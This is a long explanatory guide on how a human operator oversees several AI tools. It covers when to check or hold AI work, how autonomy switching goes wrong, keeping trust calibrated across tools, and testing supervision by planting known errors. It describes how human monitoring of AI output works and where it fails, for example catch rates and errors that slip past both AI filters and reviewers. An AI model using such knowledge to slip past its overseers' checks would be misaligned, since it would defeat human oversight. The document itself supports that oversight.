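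Checking a code change prevents an expected loss of $14 (0.1 × 0.7 × $200). The check takes 15 minutes, worth $10 at $40 an hour, so holding the change to check later is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $4.

Distraction adds another possibility, which is to check now and do it badly. The expected cost of each choice is

- release: failure rate × cost of a failure
- check now: failure rate × cost × (1 − present catch rate) + checking time
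- hold: failure rate × cost × (1 − later catch rate) + checking time + cost of the delay

Suppose that distraction halves every catch rate and that the operator will be alert again later. In dollars per item, the choices cost:

| Task class | Release | Check now, distracted | Hold, before the cost of delay | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 20.00 | 23.00 | 16.00 | Hold if the delay costs under $4; otherwise release |
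| Foreign-currency invoices | 45.00 | 26.75 | 6.50 | Hold if the delay costs under $20.25; otherwise check now |
| Customer emails | 2.00 | 1.77 | 0.87 | Hold if the delay costs under $0.90; otherwise check now |
| Standard invoices | 1.50 | 2.83 | 2.15 | Release |
| Summaries | 1.00 | 3.27 | 2.87 | Release |

This settles the conflict separately for each class of task. The invoice tool keeps processing standard invoices, where it rarely fails, but its foreign entries wait until the operator can concentrate, which does no harm as long as the payment isn't due. Reviewing ordinary code while distracted is the worst of the three choices, because it takes 15 minutes and misses most of the errors. The choice is closer for emails. A customer asking for a delivery date may not mind waiting until after lunch, but a customer whose parcel is about to go to the wrong address will mind the delay.

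Changes to the payment page need a separate calculation because a fault there might cost $2,000. If 10% of them fail, releasing one unchecked costs $200 on average, checking it while distracted costs $140, and holding it costs $70 plus the cost of the delay. The agent should hold the change unless the delay costs more than $70, in which case the operator should check it even while distracted. If the operator can quickly restore the old version of a minor page, halving the damage, a check prevents only $7 of damage and takes $10 of time, so the agent can release the change without one.

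Holding work only makes sense if the operator will have spare attention later. If tomorrow's 240 minutes are already full, each held code change displaces the review of another worth the same $14, so the gain is zero. After five days with 120 minutes each, an operator who held the eight changes they normally review each day would have 40 waiting, or ten hours of review. The agent may also have built new changes on top of the old ones. During a run of busy days, it is better to give the agent fewer jobs or have it write only plans.

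Sometimes it is easier to change the operator's attention than the tools' autonomy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organisations train overseers to recognise fatigue and rotate people to protect their attention. For a small company, this may mean that the operator takes a break or asks a colleague to read the emails.

An operator with the email filter from the previous section can also adjust its threshold. The next table shows the daily loss prevented if the operator checks foreign invoices first, then the emails the filter escalates, then code changes. The figures exclude leftover minutes and are based on normal catch rates.

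| Minutes for checking | Read every email | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | $454 | $501 | $484 |
| 120 | $342 | $389 | $372 |
| 60 | $248 | $333 | $316 |
| 30 | $194 | $237 | $288 |

The threshold of 20 is the best of the three down to an hour of attention, and only at half an hour is 50 better. In this example, a good fixed setting gets most of the benefit, and the operator needs one alternative for days with very little attention to give.

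### When to interrupt

Held work and open questions must eventually reach the operator, and when they arrive affects how well the operator deals with them. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15 professional developers over five days of ordinary work. An assistant offered 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality, at three kinds of moment. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that came after they had committed a finished piece of code, and 46% of those that came when they had just given the AI an unclear instruction. When they had just rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and actively dismissed 62%.

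The content also differed, since some suggestions reviewed finished work and others were new attempts at something the developer had just turned down, so timing may explain only part of the gap. Developers also took 45 seconds on average to respond to code the assistant had offered unprompted, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the conversation. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign of efficiency. For an operator it could equally be a warning, because response time was measured up to when the developer accepted or copied the code, and faster acceptance may be less careful. Only 27% of the participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

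*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found that breaks between tasks were good times to offer help. It recorded 398 unrequested offers of programming help. People took up 53% of them, ignored or failed to notice 35%, and were disrupted by 12%. When the assistant treated a selected piece of code or a new comment as a request for help, it often interrupted someone who didn't want any. Completing a block of code is a real break, but it happened so often that offering help each time produced too many messages. For the operator with four tools, a good compromise is to collect questions and show them after each batch of emails, except for anything that gets much worse by waiting.

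A tool can also reduce interruptions by looking for the answer itself. In the model by Wang and colleagues, agents that always asked and never searched cost 6.3% more than the best possible plan when the person was always available, but 60.1% more when the person was available only a quarter of the time. Suppose that an agent has asked a question, has no other work to do and finds the person unavailable. Another search is worthwhile if

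chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / availability) > cost of a search

where availability is the chance that the person is free in any one period. Say an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, a search costs 1.5, and the search has a 50% chance of success. If the person is available 80% of the time, the left side is 0.5 × (1 + 1/0.8), or about 1.1, and the agent should wait. If the person is available 25% of the time, it is 2.5, and the agent should search.

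An agent that finds the answer to its own question should withdraw the question. In one of the paper's examples, allowing this lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, although the chance that the operator had to answer rose from 50% to 75%, because the agent could ask early and keep searching. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a tool uses the operator's attention. The model probably undervalues having all the questions ready at once, because it treats each moment of availability as independent, whereas people tend to answer several questions in one sitting.

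The operator's attention also drifts while the tools are running. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who used agents daily described waits of a few minutes that they could neither use nor ignore. Ten often watched the agent, and eleven switched to other work. One regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it. The researchers then gave 16 people a side chat that had access to what the agent was doing and suggested decisions to review. Participants spent less time away from the task and felt less scattered, but they also reported more mental workload. Such a feature may help an operator who is losing track of the task but be a bad idea for one who is already overloaded.

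People in the interviews wanted help they could start themselves and easily ignore. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar design, in which tasks continue between visits and the user can delegate, adjust or check them when convenient. This protects the operator's main work, but the operator has to remember to come back, since a tool that fails silently gives no reminder.

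### How switching goes wrong

A system that reacts to every small change may switch back and forth between levels of autonomy. In the experiment by Ruff and colleagues, the group whose autonomy followed performance had significantly more changes of level than the group on a timer, but no better results. Engineers usually prevent such switching with two thresholds, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

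Suppose that software scores the operator's attention every five minutes. The true score is steady at 50, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. With a single threshold at 50, the error alone would make the tools change mode about six times an hour. If the tools reduced their autonomy below 40 and restored it above 60, they would change mode about twice an hour. With thresholds of 30 and 70, they would change about once every four hours. Wider thresholds take longer to respond to a real change, but the delay matters little for most office work because periods of good or poor attention last for hours.

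Operators can also lose track of whether they or the tool is in charge. For example, the email tool might switch from drafting replies to sending them because the operator looks busy, while the operator still plans to read the drafts later. A review by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory warns that badly managed transitions can be catastrophic in high-stakes settings, and it calls for displays that tell pilots what the automation is doing now and what it will do shortly. The operator's display should likewise show each tool's current level of autonomy, when it last changed and why. It also helps if a change applies only to new tasks, so that a reply drafted for approval still waits for approval.

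A bright message announcing a change of mode could make the operator miss a more important change elsewhere on the screen. In a preliminary experiment with 16 other people, Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants noticed 35% of icon movements in normal conditions but only 13% when a status bar flashed at the same time to request help for the ground vehicle.

Software does more damage when it mistakes a distracted operator for an alert one than when it makes the opposite mistake. It sends over work that needs careful review, and errors get through with a human approval attached. Holding ten code changes because it wrongly judged the operator to be distracted only loses the operator some time. The software should therefore require stronger evidence to loosen restrictions than to tighten them, although an operator who often comes back to needlessly held work will probably turn the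 feature off.

Attention data can also benefit people other than the person it describes. *AttenTrack* (2025), which presents a method for tracking phone users' attention, suggests sending them advertisements when they are unfocused, because interrupting them then is less disruptive and they may respond more. An employer who collects gaze or heart data to adjust the tools could also use it to compare staff or blame someone for a missed error. Employees who expect this might try to look alert, perhaps by staring at the screen, which would make the data less accurate. Because the evidence for sensors in this kind of work is so weak, an employer has little justification for the intrusion. Queue length, the operator's calendar and a "busy" button reveal much less about the person and are enough to make the adjustments in the tables above.

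### Who should make the switch

One clear advantage of automatic switching is that it requires nothing from someone who is already busy. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people monitor an automated system, manage resources and do a tracking task that could be manual or automatic. In one experiment, the tracking task switched modes according to electrical activity in the participant's brain. In another, participants chose the mode themselves. Those who chose did worse at managing resources, reported more workload and were less aware of the gauge settings.

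Those results come from two separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. The tasks also required quick switching, whereas an operator of AI tools might change settings twice a day, and deciding once in the morning that the day is a busy one takes little effort.

As a compromise, the software can suggest a change and the operator can accept it. This keeps the operator informed, but *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* points out that accepting each suggestion is an extra task. That task would also come when the operator has least time for it. *Teaming with Technology* reports healthier trust when the person's state or an event triggers the change, the system explains it, and the person can quickly override it. It reports more problems with changes that follow poor performance if those changes are opaque or badly timed.

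For the operator with four tools, all this favours a few settings chosen in advance. These might be a normal mode and a busy mode. The busy mode would hold foreign invoices and payment-page changes, release minor code changes that are easy to undo, and save questions for the next break. The operator can turn it on with one click, and the calendar can turn it on before a meeting. Software may also tighten a setting by itself, for example by pausing new coding jobs when ten changes are waiting for review. Only the operator should be able to let the email tool send replies that nobody has read, because changing the mode later cannot recall them.

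## Keeping trust matched to each tool

An operator may have good settings for every tool and still check some of the work too lightly, because how carefully people check depends partly on how much they trust the tool. Calibrated trust means relying on a tool as much as its record in each task class warrants. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes how people who trust an imperfect system too much become complacent, while those who trust it too little don't use it for work it could have done well.

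Someone with several tools may also form a single impression of all of them. The operator's four tools make 7.78 errors a day in 220 items, or about 3.5%. An operator who expected that rate everywhere would think that checking a code change takes $10 of time to prevent a $5 loss. They would release every change unread, although a check really prevents a $14 loss. They would also spend $2 checking each standard invoice, expecting to prevent a loss of nearly $10 when the true figure is $1.35.

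### Trusting several tools as one

Suppose a car's adaptive cruise control fails. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) distinguishes drivers who then lose trust only in the cruise control (component-specific trust) from those who also lose trust in the car's other automated systems (system-wide trust).

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested whether people judge each aid separately or all of them together. Their 36 participants steered a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid that warned of failures. The aids differed in reliability, but people seemed to combine their experience of both into one overall estimate. In the version they published in 2010, each aid was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one.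 In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out that the sample was small and that one bad aid made up half of the system.

Rice's group then added more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Telling people about the aids and giving them feedback improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested largely system-wide trust. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect, but the unreliable aid reduced people's dependence on the others.

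False alarms from the bad aid did this more than misses did, making people less willing to act on the good aids' warnings (compliance) and less willing to assume that all was well when the good aids were silent (reliance). But a filter that raises some false alarms can still be useful. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, and that systems prone to misses appear to be harmful. An operator whose email filter often raises false alarms might keep it, but should watch for signs that they are starting to dismiss warnings about code as well.

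Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied a task closer to supervising agents than watching gauges is. People supervised four simulated drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate and people received information about performance, they made more mistakes, checked the labels more often and spent longer on each check. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those were always right.

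Shaw's report gives more detail on what is probably the same experiment. The 161 students received target labels from four drones. Three were always accurate, and the fourth was 100% accurate for some students and 70% for others. Before accepting a label, a student could look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds. Half of the students knew each drone's accuracy in advance and learned after every response whether they had been right. When one drone was inaccurate, these students rated it lower than the good ones, while uninformed students rated and checked all four about equally. But the information had much less effect on the students' own accuracy. Students could apparently tell which drone was bad and still let it affect how they treated the others.

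In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone made them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated these experiments with several language-model tools. In the closest study, by Biswas and colleagues, people's estimates of an AI's accuracy carried over only partly from one task to the next. The operator's four tools do different jobs, which may make them easier to keep apart than four identical drones. The greater danger may be within the invoice tool, because its standard and foreign invoices look almost alike.

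### When distrust should spread

Losing trust in one tool because another has failed is sometimes sensible. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a provider's update has damaged its model's reading of dates. A damaged model gets half of the dates in a test wrong, and a sound one gets 2% wrong. If the invoice tool then misreads a date, the chance that the update did damage rises to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 57%

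That is a reason to suspect the dates from every tool that uses the updated model, but not to be equally suspicious of those tools' arithmetic or of a tool that runs on another model.

Surveys about imagined failures are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments that people are mistaken to let distrust spread from one device to others. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight and rate five automated devices. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Whether people had read about the failure accounted for 37% of the variation in their average ratings. In a similar survey of 120 people, about a rental car with a faulty fuel light, the figure was 33%. The average ratings in both surveys include the device that failed, so these percentages exaggerate how far distrust spread to the others. A passenger who sees the masks drop for no reason also has some grounds to wonder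 how well the airline maintains the rest of the aircraft, whereas participants in the gauge and drone experiments who knew that the other aids were perfect had no such grounds.

How negatively a person feels when automation fails was the only one of about a dozen characteristics in the surveys that predicted a loss of trust in devices that had not failed. It explained 21% of the variation in that loss in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Age, income and familiarity with automation were among the characteristics that did not predict the loss.

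Experienced operators may be better at judging each system separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors. Thirteen fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic simulator, each with four drones, and four of the missions included an unreliable drone. The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. With 13 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons wants to see it repeated. The pilots also had to report unusual behaviour and choose one drone for a strike, which may have made them judge each drone separately. An operator of AI tools can do something similar by recording each error under the tool that made it and the class of task.

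It is harder to match trust to each part of some systems, such as a swarm of drones that adjust their movements to their nearest neighbours. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* describes an online study in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its members were damaged, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets it found. A coding agent that splits its work among subagents is somewhat similar, because the operator receives one combined result and may have no way to tell which subagent deserves less trust.

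### Complacency and the best rate of checking

The opposite problem is trusting a tool too much. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people used two versions of a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, which was much like the 1996 experiment on temporary manual control, they handled manual tracking and fuel management while watching for malfunctions that an automated monitor missed. For some people, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

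After about 20 minutes, people who also had manual tasks were substantially worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. People with no manual tasks detected failures very well, whether or not reliability varied. The problem therefore seems to arise when other tasks compete for attention and the automation behaves the same way for a long time. An operator who looks over invoices between phone calls is in a similar position, and may do better to set aside ten minutes for invoices alone.

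Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. Nobody can watch several things constantly, so even someone who checks them at the best possible rate will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out that rate and then show that people check less often.

The operator's plan, for example, covers only eight of the 20 code changes a day, so the operator finds 0.56 of the two faulty ones on average, or 28%. Spending more time on code would leave less for emails or foreign invoices, where the same time prevents more loss. An outsider who saw only that 72% of the faults got through might wrongly call the operator complacent.

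Later researchers tried to calculate the best rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation like the one from 1993. When the model was applied to earlier data, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored inefficiently, which fits the complacency account. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This conclusion depends on the model's costs, which make the same strategy best however reliable the automation is. Under the loss-per-minute rule, by contrast, a tool that fails less often needs fewer checks.

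*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) directly measured how thoroughly people checked an automated aid. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis, which students could verify by opening the instrument readings. Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Students who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. This measure is better evidence than a count of missed failures, although opening every reading isn't necessarily the best policy for someone who also has other tasks.

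People can also open the evidence without noticing what is in it. In a later experiment with the same simulation, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) found that five of the 11 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had looked at. A log showing that the operator opened each contract would therefore not prove that the operator had checked it.

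The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. Moray and Inagaki's objection is still a good reason not to infer complacency from missed errors alone.

### When a tool is worse than none

If a tool is unreliable enough, calibrated trust may mean not using it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms. More reliable aids helped people more, and below a reliability of about 70%, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload.

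An aid can't mislead someone who ignores it, so this finding depends on how people use bad aids. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and an operator is 75% sure of one, which is odds of three to one. If an aid that is right 60% of the time disagrees, and its errors are independent of the operator's, the operator should divide those odds by only 1.5, which leaves them 67% sure. If the aid were 96% reliable, they should divide the odds by 24 and change their mind.

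People don't weigh advice this precisely. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. Earlier work by the same group found that people using such aids fell well short of the best possible performance. A good aid can therefore help less in practice than you would expect from its accuracy, even when that accuracy is well above 70%.

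The 70% figure is an average over many tasks, mostly detection and diagnosis, and does not transfer well to tools that produce work. One reason is that a useless tool can have high accuracy. Only 2% of the email tool's replies are bad, so a filter that never flagged a reply would be right 98% of the time.

The break-even point also depends on the alternative. Suppose that entering a foreign invoice by hand takes nine minutes, worth $6, and that the operator gets 1% of them wrong. At $300 per error, each entry costs $9 in all. With the tool, the operator spends $2 on a check, redoes the 90% of errors that the check finds, and pays for the rest. If the tool's failure rate is *f*, the cost is

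2 + (0.9*f* × 9) + (0.1*f* × 300)

This equals $9 when *f* is about 18%, so the tool has to be right at least 82% of the time to be worth using. At 85%, it is barely worth using, and the estimate is uncertain enough that it might not be. If an error cost $30 instead of $300, the break-even reliability would be about 50%.

### What helps people calibrate

The best-supported way to keep trust matched to a tool is to let people experience its real failures. Reichenbach and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), operators who had experienced failures of the aid in training were less complacent than those who had only been told that failures could happen. Later experiments show that this benefit is narrow.

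| Mistake in the test | Experiment | Without an earlier failure | After an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a fault the first time the alarm stayed silent | Bahner and colleagues | 80% | 18% (earlier silent alarms) |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | Bahner and colleagues | About 74% | About 74% (earlier silent alarms) |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | Reichenbach and colleagues | 20% | 5% (an earlier wrong diagnosis) |

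Students whose alarm had missed faults in training became better at noticing faults without an alarm, but no better at questioning a diagnosis. Other students, in a 2006 experiment, saw wrong diagnoses in training instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the alarm was silent. People evidently can trust two functions of one aid separately, which is hard to reconcile with system-wide trust as a general rule. They may apply one level of trust to similar gauges or drones and separate levels to functions that feel different, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

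The evidence comes from small numbers of people. Bahner and colleagues analysed 23 students, and the second time the alarm stayed silent, 22% of the untrained group overlooked the fault, close to the trained group's 18%, presumably because the untrained students had learned from the first time. Reichenbach and colleagues tested 88 students, but only 11 accepted the wrong diagnosis. The benefit of an early failure lasted through two hours of work, but neither experiment followed people for weeks. The 2010 review also warns that training can't prevent automation bias. Training can still reduce the bias, and the study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues supports this, since people fixed more silent defects after seeing what they had missed.

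For the operator, this means collecting real errors from every task class. Studying a summary that omits a notice period won't help anyone spot a Canadian invoice entered in US dollars. Before taking over the email queue, a new colleague could practice on a mix of good and bad results without being told which are which.

Another remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before its suggestion appeared, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than displays that showed the AI's answer with an explanation. But people disliked the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than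 others. The main comparison combined the designs, so it doesn't show how much the early judgement contributed.

Such a judgement takes almost no extra work for foreign invoices, because the operator has to calculate the converted amount anyway. Writing a code change before the agent does would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but the operator could first note which files ought to change.

Displaying each tool's reliability has had more mixed results. In the experiment that Shaw describes, it improved people's ratings more than their decisions, and in the one by Geels and colleagues it improved performance without ending system-wide trust. Changing the format may not help much. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis, describes three experiments in which people saw an aid's judgement as a raw signal, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or words. The aid improved performance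 in every format, but people still used it very inefficiently. A label such as "17 of 20 correct" beside each foreign invoice takes little effort to add and is worth having, but an instruction such as "check before payment" makes it clear what the operator should do.

Giving each tool its own name, colour or window has the least support. Lyons and colleagues gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, but detected no effect on the pilots' trust. However, the pilots already judged the drones separately, so the labels had little to improve. If the operator uses visual separation, marking foreign invoices would make more sense than giving the invoice and email tools different colours, because the largest difference in reliability is between two kinds of invoice handled by the same tool.

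## Testing whether the supervision works

Suppose the four tools have been running for six months, and the company's owner wants to know whether the operator's checking works. The most direct test is to plant known errors in ordinary work and count how many the operator catches. The operator's confidence isn't enough evidence, because the people Dissanayake and colleagues tested were often highly confident about code whose defects they had missed. A lack of complaints also proves little, since silent failures seldom produce any.

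### Planting known errors

The operator mustn't know where the errors are, so a colleague has to place them, or a program can insert them at random from a prepared collection. The procedure is:

1. Collect real errors from graded samples of each tool's work and copy them into new items.
2. Discard any that the automatic tests would catch, because the operator's job is to find the silent ones.
3. Mix the rest into the day's work at random times, along with some sound items that look suspicious.
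4. Record the operator's verdict, the time of day and the length of each check.
5. Block every planted error before it can leave the company, and show the operator the results at the end of the day.

The sound items are there because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The collection should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Clauses missing from a contract summary are similarly hard for a person to spot.

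Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the same doubt applies to any test that uses planted errors. A colleague can estimate the operator's catch rate for real errors by carefully regrading some work the operator has already reviewed, without seeing the verdicts. If the colleague finds six real faults and the operator had caught two of them, the catch rate is about 33%. That estimate is rough, and it is probably too high because it leaves out faults that both people missed.

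### What the results can show

Suppose the colleague plants ten errors in each tool's work over a month:

| Tool | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Invoice tool | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Summariser | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Coding agent | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| All four | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

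(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many errors. Ten errors per tool are enough to suspect a problem with the code reviews but not to confirm it, so the colleague plants 40 new errors, all in code. The operator catches 14 of them, or 35%, with an interval from about 22% to 50%.

The checking plan was based on a 70% catch rate for code. At 35%, the loss prevented per minute falls from $0.93 to (0.1 × 0.35 × 200)/15, or $0.47, almost the same as for standard invoices. Each review now prevents $7 of loss but takes $10 of the operator's time. The break-even catch rate is 50%, so ordinary code reviews in their present form are probably not worth doing. Reviews of the payment page are still worth doing, because a fault there costs $2,000 and each review prevents $70 of loss even at a 35% catch rate.

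Before giving up on the other reviews, the operator could test the five-minute version, which would prevent $1 of loss a minute even at a 25% catch rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some reason to expect that the first few minutes of a check are the most productive, although its reviewer was an AI model. The model looked for one wrong figure in each draft, such as a number from the wrong period or another company. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine.

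The time of day may matter too. Suppose the operator caught ten of the 20 errors planted in code before lunch and four of the 20 planted after it. If the time of day made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. That is weak evidence, but moving the code reviews to the morning takes almost no effort, so the operator might as well try it.

### The cost and ethics of planting errors

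If the planted errors are added to the operator's normal workload, reviewing 40 code changes takes ten hours, worth $400, while reviewing 40 emails takes 40 minutes, worth about $27. If the code test reveals that each of eight daily reviews loses $3, ending that $24 daily loss would recover the cost of the test in about 17 working days. Planting errors in changes the operator would review anyway is cheaper, but somebody must then make sure the correct version goes out.

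Planting errors frequently can distort the result. The operator normally finds faults in about 10% of code changes. Two planted errors a day would raise the share of faulty changes in the review queue to 28%, which would make anyone more suspicious. Planting errors less often is more realistic, but the test takes longer. The operator should also leave planted errors out of each tool's failure rate, or the tools will look worse than they are.

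A planted error must never reach anyone who could act on it. A test email can use a dummy address, and a test invoice can have a supplier number that the payment system rejects. Planting a fault in the live payment page would be reckless, since a test copy works just as well.

Secret tests may also damage the operator's trust in the employer. It seems fairer to tell the operator that tests take place, and why, without revealing when. Telling them may itself raise the catch rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This improvement is a benefit if the tests continue indefinitely, but if they run for only one month, the catch rate they measure will probably be higher than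 the rate for the rest of the year.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors but warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An operator whose bonus depended on the catch rate might learn to spot the kinds of error a colleague usually plants and neglect everything else. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. It is best not to use missed errors in decisions about pay or discipline.

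### With and without the operator

An error planted directly in the operator's queue tests only the operator. To test the whole arrangement, the colleague has to plant the error before any filter. If the email filter escalates 70% of bad replies and the operator catches 90% of those, the arrangement catches only 63%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers identify. It also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix. For the email tool, an error counts as caught only if the operator catches it before the reply is sent.

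The catch rate also doesn't account for mistakes that the operator introduces. To measure the operator's net effect, the software can save each of the email tool's drafts before the operator edits it and compare it with the reply that was sent. Suppose two of 100 drafts are bad and the operator corrects 1.8 of them on average, but introduces a mistake into 1% of the sound ones. Customers then receive about 1.2 bad replies instead of two. The checking prevents about $82 of loss a day, rather than the $180 calculated from corrections alone, and the operator's time costs $67. Only the edited replies need grading, because the others are identical in both versions. The grader shouldn't know which version is which.

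Errors found later are worth tracing back to the step that let them through. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for each piece of AI-generated work, whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the work had, and when someone found them. An error in work that nobody reviewed suggests a flaw in the checking plan, while an error in work that the operator approved suggests a flaw in the check itself. If the operator rejected the work and it went out anyway, the software or the handover is at fault.

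Tracing works only for errors that someone discovers. Errors in summaries are almost never discovered, so a record of discovered errors would make the summariser look like the safest tool.

### Warning signs

Some signs of poor checking are already in the records and cost nothing to collect. Each of them also has harmless explanations.

| Sign | What may be wrong | What else could explain it | How to find out |
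|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items take no longer to review than easy ones | The operator skims everything | A good display has made the hard items easier to check | Plant errors in both hard and easy items |
| Reviews get faster while approvals stay the same | Attention is fading | The operator has become more skilled | Repeat an earlier test with new errors |
| The operator rejects almost nothing | Approval has become automatic | The tool rarely fails | Compare rejections with the known failure rate |
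| The operator can't explain an approval | The operator never understood the work | The operator has forgotten, or is nervous | Ask soon afterwards, with the work on screen |

Review time is particularly hard to interpret. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy, so a shorter review is not necessarily worse.

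A shortage of rejections is easier to judge because the failure rate predicts how many to expect. If 2% of email replies are bad and the operator catches 90% of them, the operator should reject about 1.8 of every 100. At 100 replies a day, a day with no rejections would happen 16% of the time, but three in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. For standard invoices, the operator would find nothing wrong in 100 checks about 64% of the time, so a clean record there means very little.

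Bodkin and colleagues propose a detailed test of whether people at companies that develop advanced AI can explain what they approved. An independent auditor picks a piece of work at short notice and questions the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. Those being questioned can use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. Each important aspect of the work must be understood by at least one of them, and that understanding must date from when they approved the work. A failed audit stops the release of anything that depends on the work, but individuals face no punishment.

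If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, nine random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 45 audits. The operator could try a small version by explaining one randomly chosen code change a week to a colleague, including how it might fail and what evidence justified approving it. Nobody has yet piloted the full procedure. Someone can explain a change well and still overlook its defect, so planted errors are still needed alongside these audits.

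### Does supervising wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents and conclude that supervising these agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. Their position paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiments.

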